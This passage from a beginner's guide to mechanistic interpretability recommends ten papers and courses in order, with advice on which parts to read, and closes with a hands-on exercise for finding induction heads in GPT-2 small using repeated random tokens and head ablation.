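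Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers a different kind of practice, in which readers work out what algorithm a small trained network has learned. In one puzzle, the network counts how many different symbols occur in a list of ten. Each puzzle comes with a starter notebook and the trained weights. For larger models, the free software libraries TransformerLens and nnsight let users record and change activations without writing the code from scratch.

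Nanda also reports that newcomers to the field often publish a paper at a leading conference within a few months of joining MATS, a mentoring programme. This is good evidence that the technical barrier is low, but these people had passed a selection process and had weekly guidance from an experienced mentor. Nanda says a good mentor greatly speeds up learning and finding one should be a priority.

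A beginner can run a real experiment within weeks, but it takes longer to learn which experiments are worth running and which published results to trust. Courses don't entirely solve this problem. *How ARENA course material gets made* explains that ARENA's interpretability exercises should cover active areas of research, which is one reason they leave out causal tracing despite its influence. That helps students reach current work sooner, but makes them less likely to know the older literature and more likely to repeat it. The weights of Claude models are not public, so people outside Anthropic can test Anthropic's methods on other models but can't rerun its best-known experiments.

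### Ten things to read or do, in order

This order suits someone who can write simple programs in Python.

1. ***Zoom In* (2020).** Read it for the car detector and the three claims about features, circuits and universality. Skip the closing discussion of interpretability as a young science. Cammarata, one of its authors, has since withdrawn its example of superposition.

2. **ARENA's "Transformers from Scratch".** Build a working transformer, because the later papers assume that you know what every matrix does. Skip the chapter before it if you already know PyTorch, the standard programming library for neural networks. Most recent models differ from the GPT-2 design in details such as gated neurons.

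3. ***A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).** Read the sections on the residual stream, the two parts of an attention head, skip-trigrams and induction heads. Skip the tensors and eigenvalues. Afterwards, read the correction near the end of the page and Olah's note of July 2025. The discussion questions by Loftus and colleagues make good pencil exercises. One asks why joining the heads' outputs and multiplying by one matrix is the same as treating each head separately.

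4. ***In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).** Concentrate on how the authors grade their evidence and on the ablation experiments. Skip the plots for individual models. Later studies found that other heads matter more for few-shot tasks in larger models.

5. ***Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).** Nanda recommends reading the first two sections and the discussion of strategy closely, and skimming the geometry and the changes during training. Researchers now dispute how much superposition explains about neurons, and they have found features that lie along curves.

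6. ***Interpretability in the Wild* (2022).** Take from it a complete example of a circuit and the three criteria for judging one. Nanda learned a lot from reproducing this circuit but doubts that the paper itself repays close reading, so you can skip most of the detail about individual heads. Other researchers have since shown that its main score depends heavily on the method of ablation. Nanda sees little value in more circuits of this kind found by hand in small models.

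7. ***Towards Monosemanticity* (2023).** Read how a sparse autoencoder works and how the authors test the feature for Arabic script. Skip the advice on training, since a beginner only needs to use an autoencoder that someone else has trained. Follow it with Google DeepMind's negative results of March 2025.

8. ***On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).** Choose two case studies, such as the ones about Dallas and rhyming, and read the limitations carefully. Leave the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, until you want to build a graph. ARENA's exercises teach you to do this from scratch and then with circuit-tracer, a free library. Newer methods also explain attention patterns or use neurons in place of learned features.

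9. ***Mechanistic?* (2024).** Use its history as an index to older work on probes, attention and neurons. Skip the appendix on other vague terms. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that the AI safety community might one day turn away from the field. So far, teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from complete reverse engineering, but not from interpretability.

10. ***Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025).** More than 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofit groups wrote this review, and they don't agree on everything. Use the list of contents to find the problems that interest you and skip the rest. The review dates from January 2025, before attribution graphs and the recent disputes about aims and neurons. For those, read *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* alongside Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*,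 which is much more hopeful about understanding whole networks.

### An exercise with 50 random tokens

After reading the founding paper, a beginner can look for induction heads in GPT-2 small, using TransformerLens in a free online notebook. The exercise adapts a test by Elhage and colleagues that uses repeated random tokens.

1. Draw 50 tokens at random from the model's vocabulary of 50,257. Give the model a start marker followed by the same 50 tokens twice.
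2. Measure the loss at each token. Nothing can predict the first copy, so the average loss there should be at least about ln(50,257) = 10.8. In the second copy, the loss should fall sharply after the first token or two.
3. For each of the 144 heads, take the average attention from tokens in the second copy to the position 49 places back. That position holds the token that followed the present token's first occurrence, so heads with high averages are candidates for induction heads.
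4. Ablate the five strongest candidates by replacing their outputs with averages, and measure the loss on the second copy again. Do the same with five heads chosen at random.
5. Restore these heads and look for heads that attend one place back. Ablate the strongest of them in the early layers, and check whether the candidates still attend 49 places back.

An error of one position in step 3 changes which heads the test finds. At 50 places back, it finds duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the same token. Step 5 tests key composition. If the candidates depend on the previous-token heads, they should lose much of their attention to the right position when those heads are ablated. It's best to write down a prediction before each step. If ablating one previous-token head has little effect, another may be doing the same job, and ablating both together would test that.
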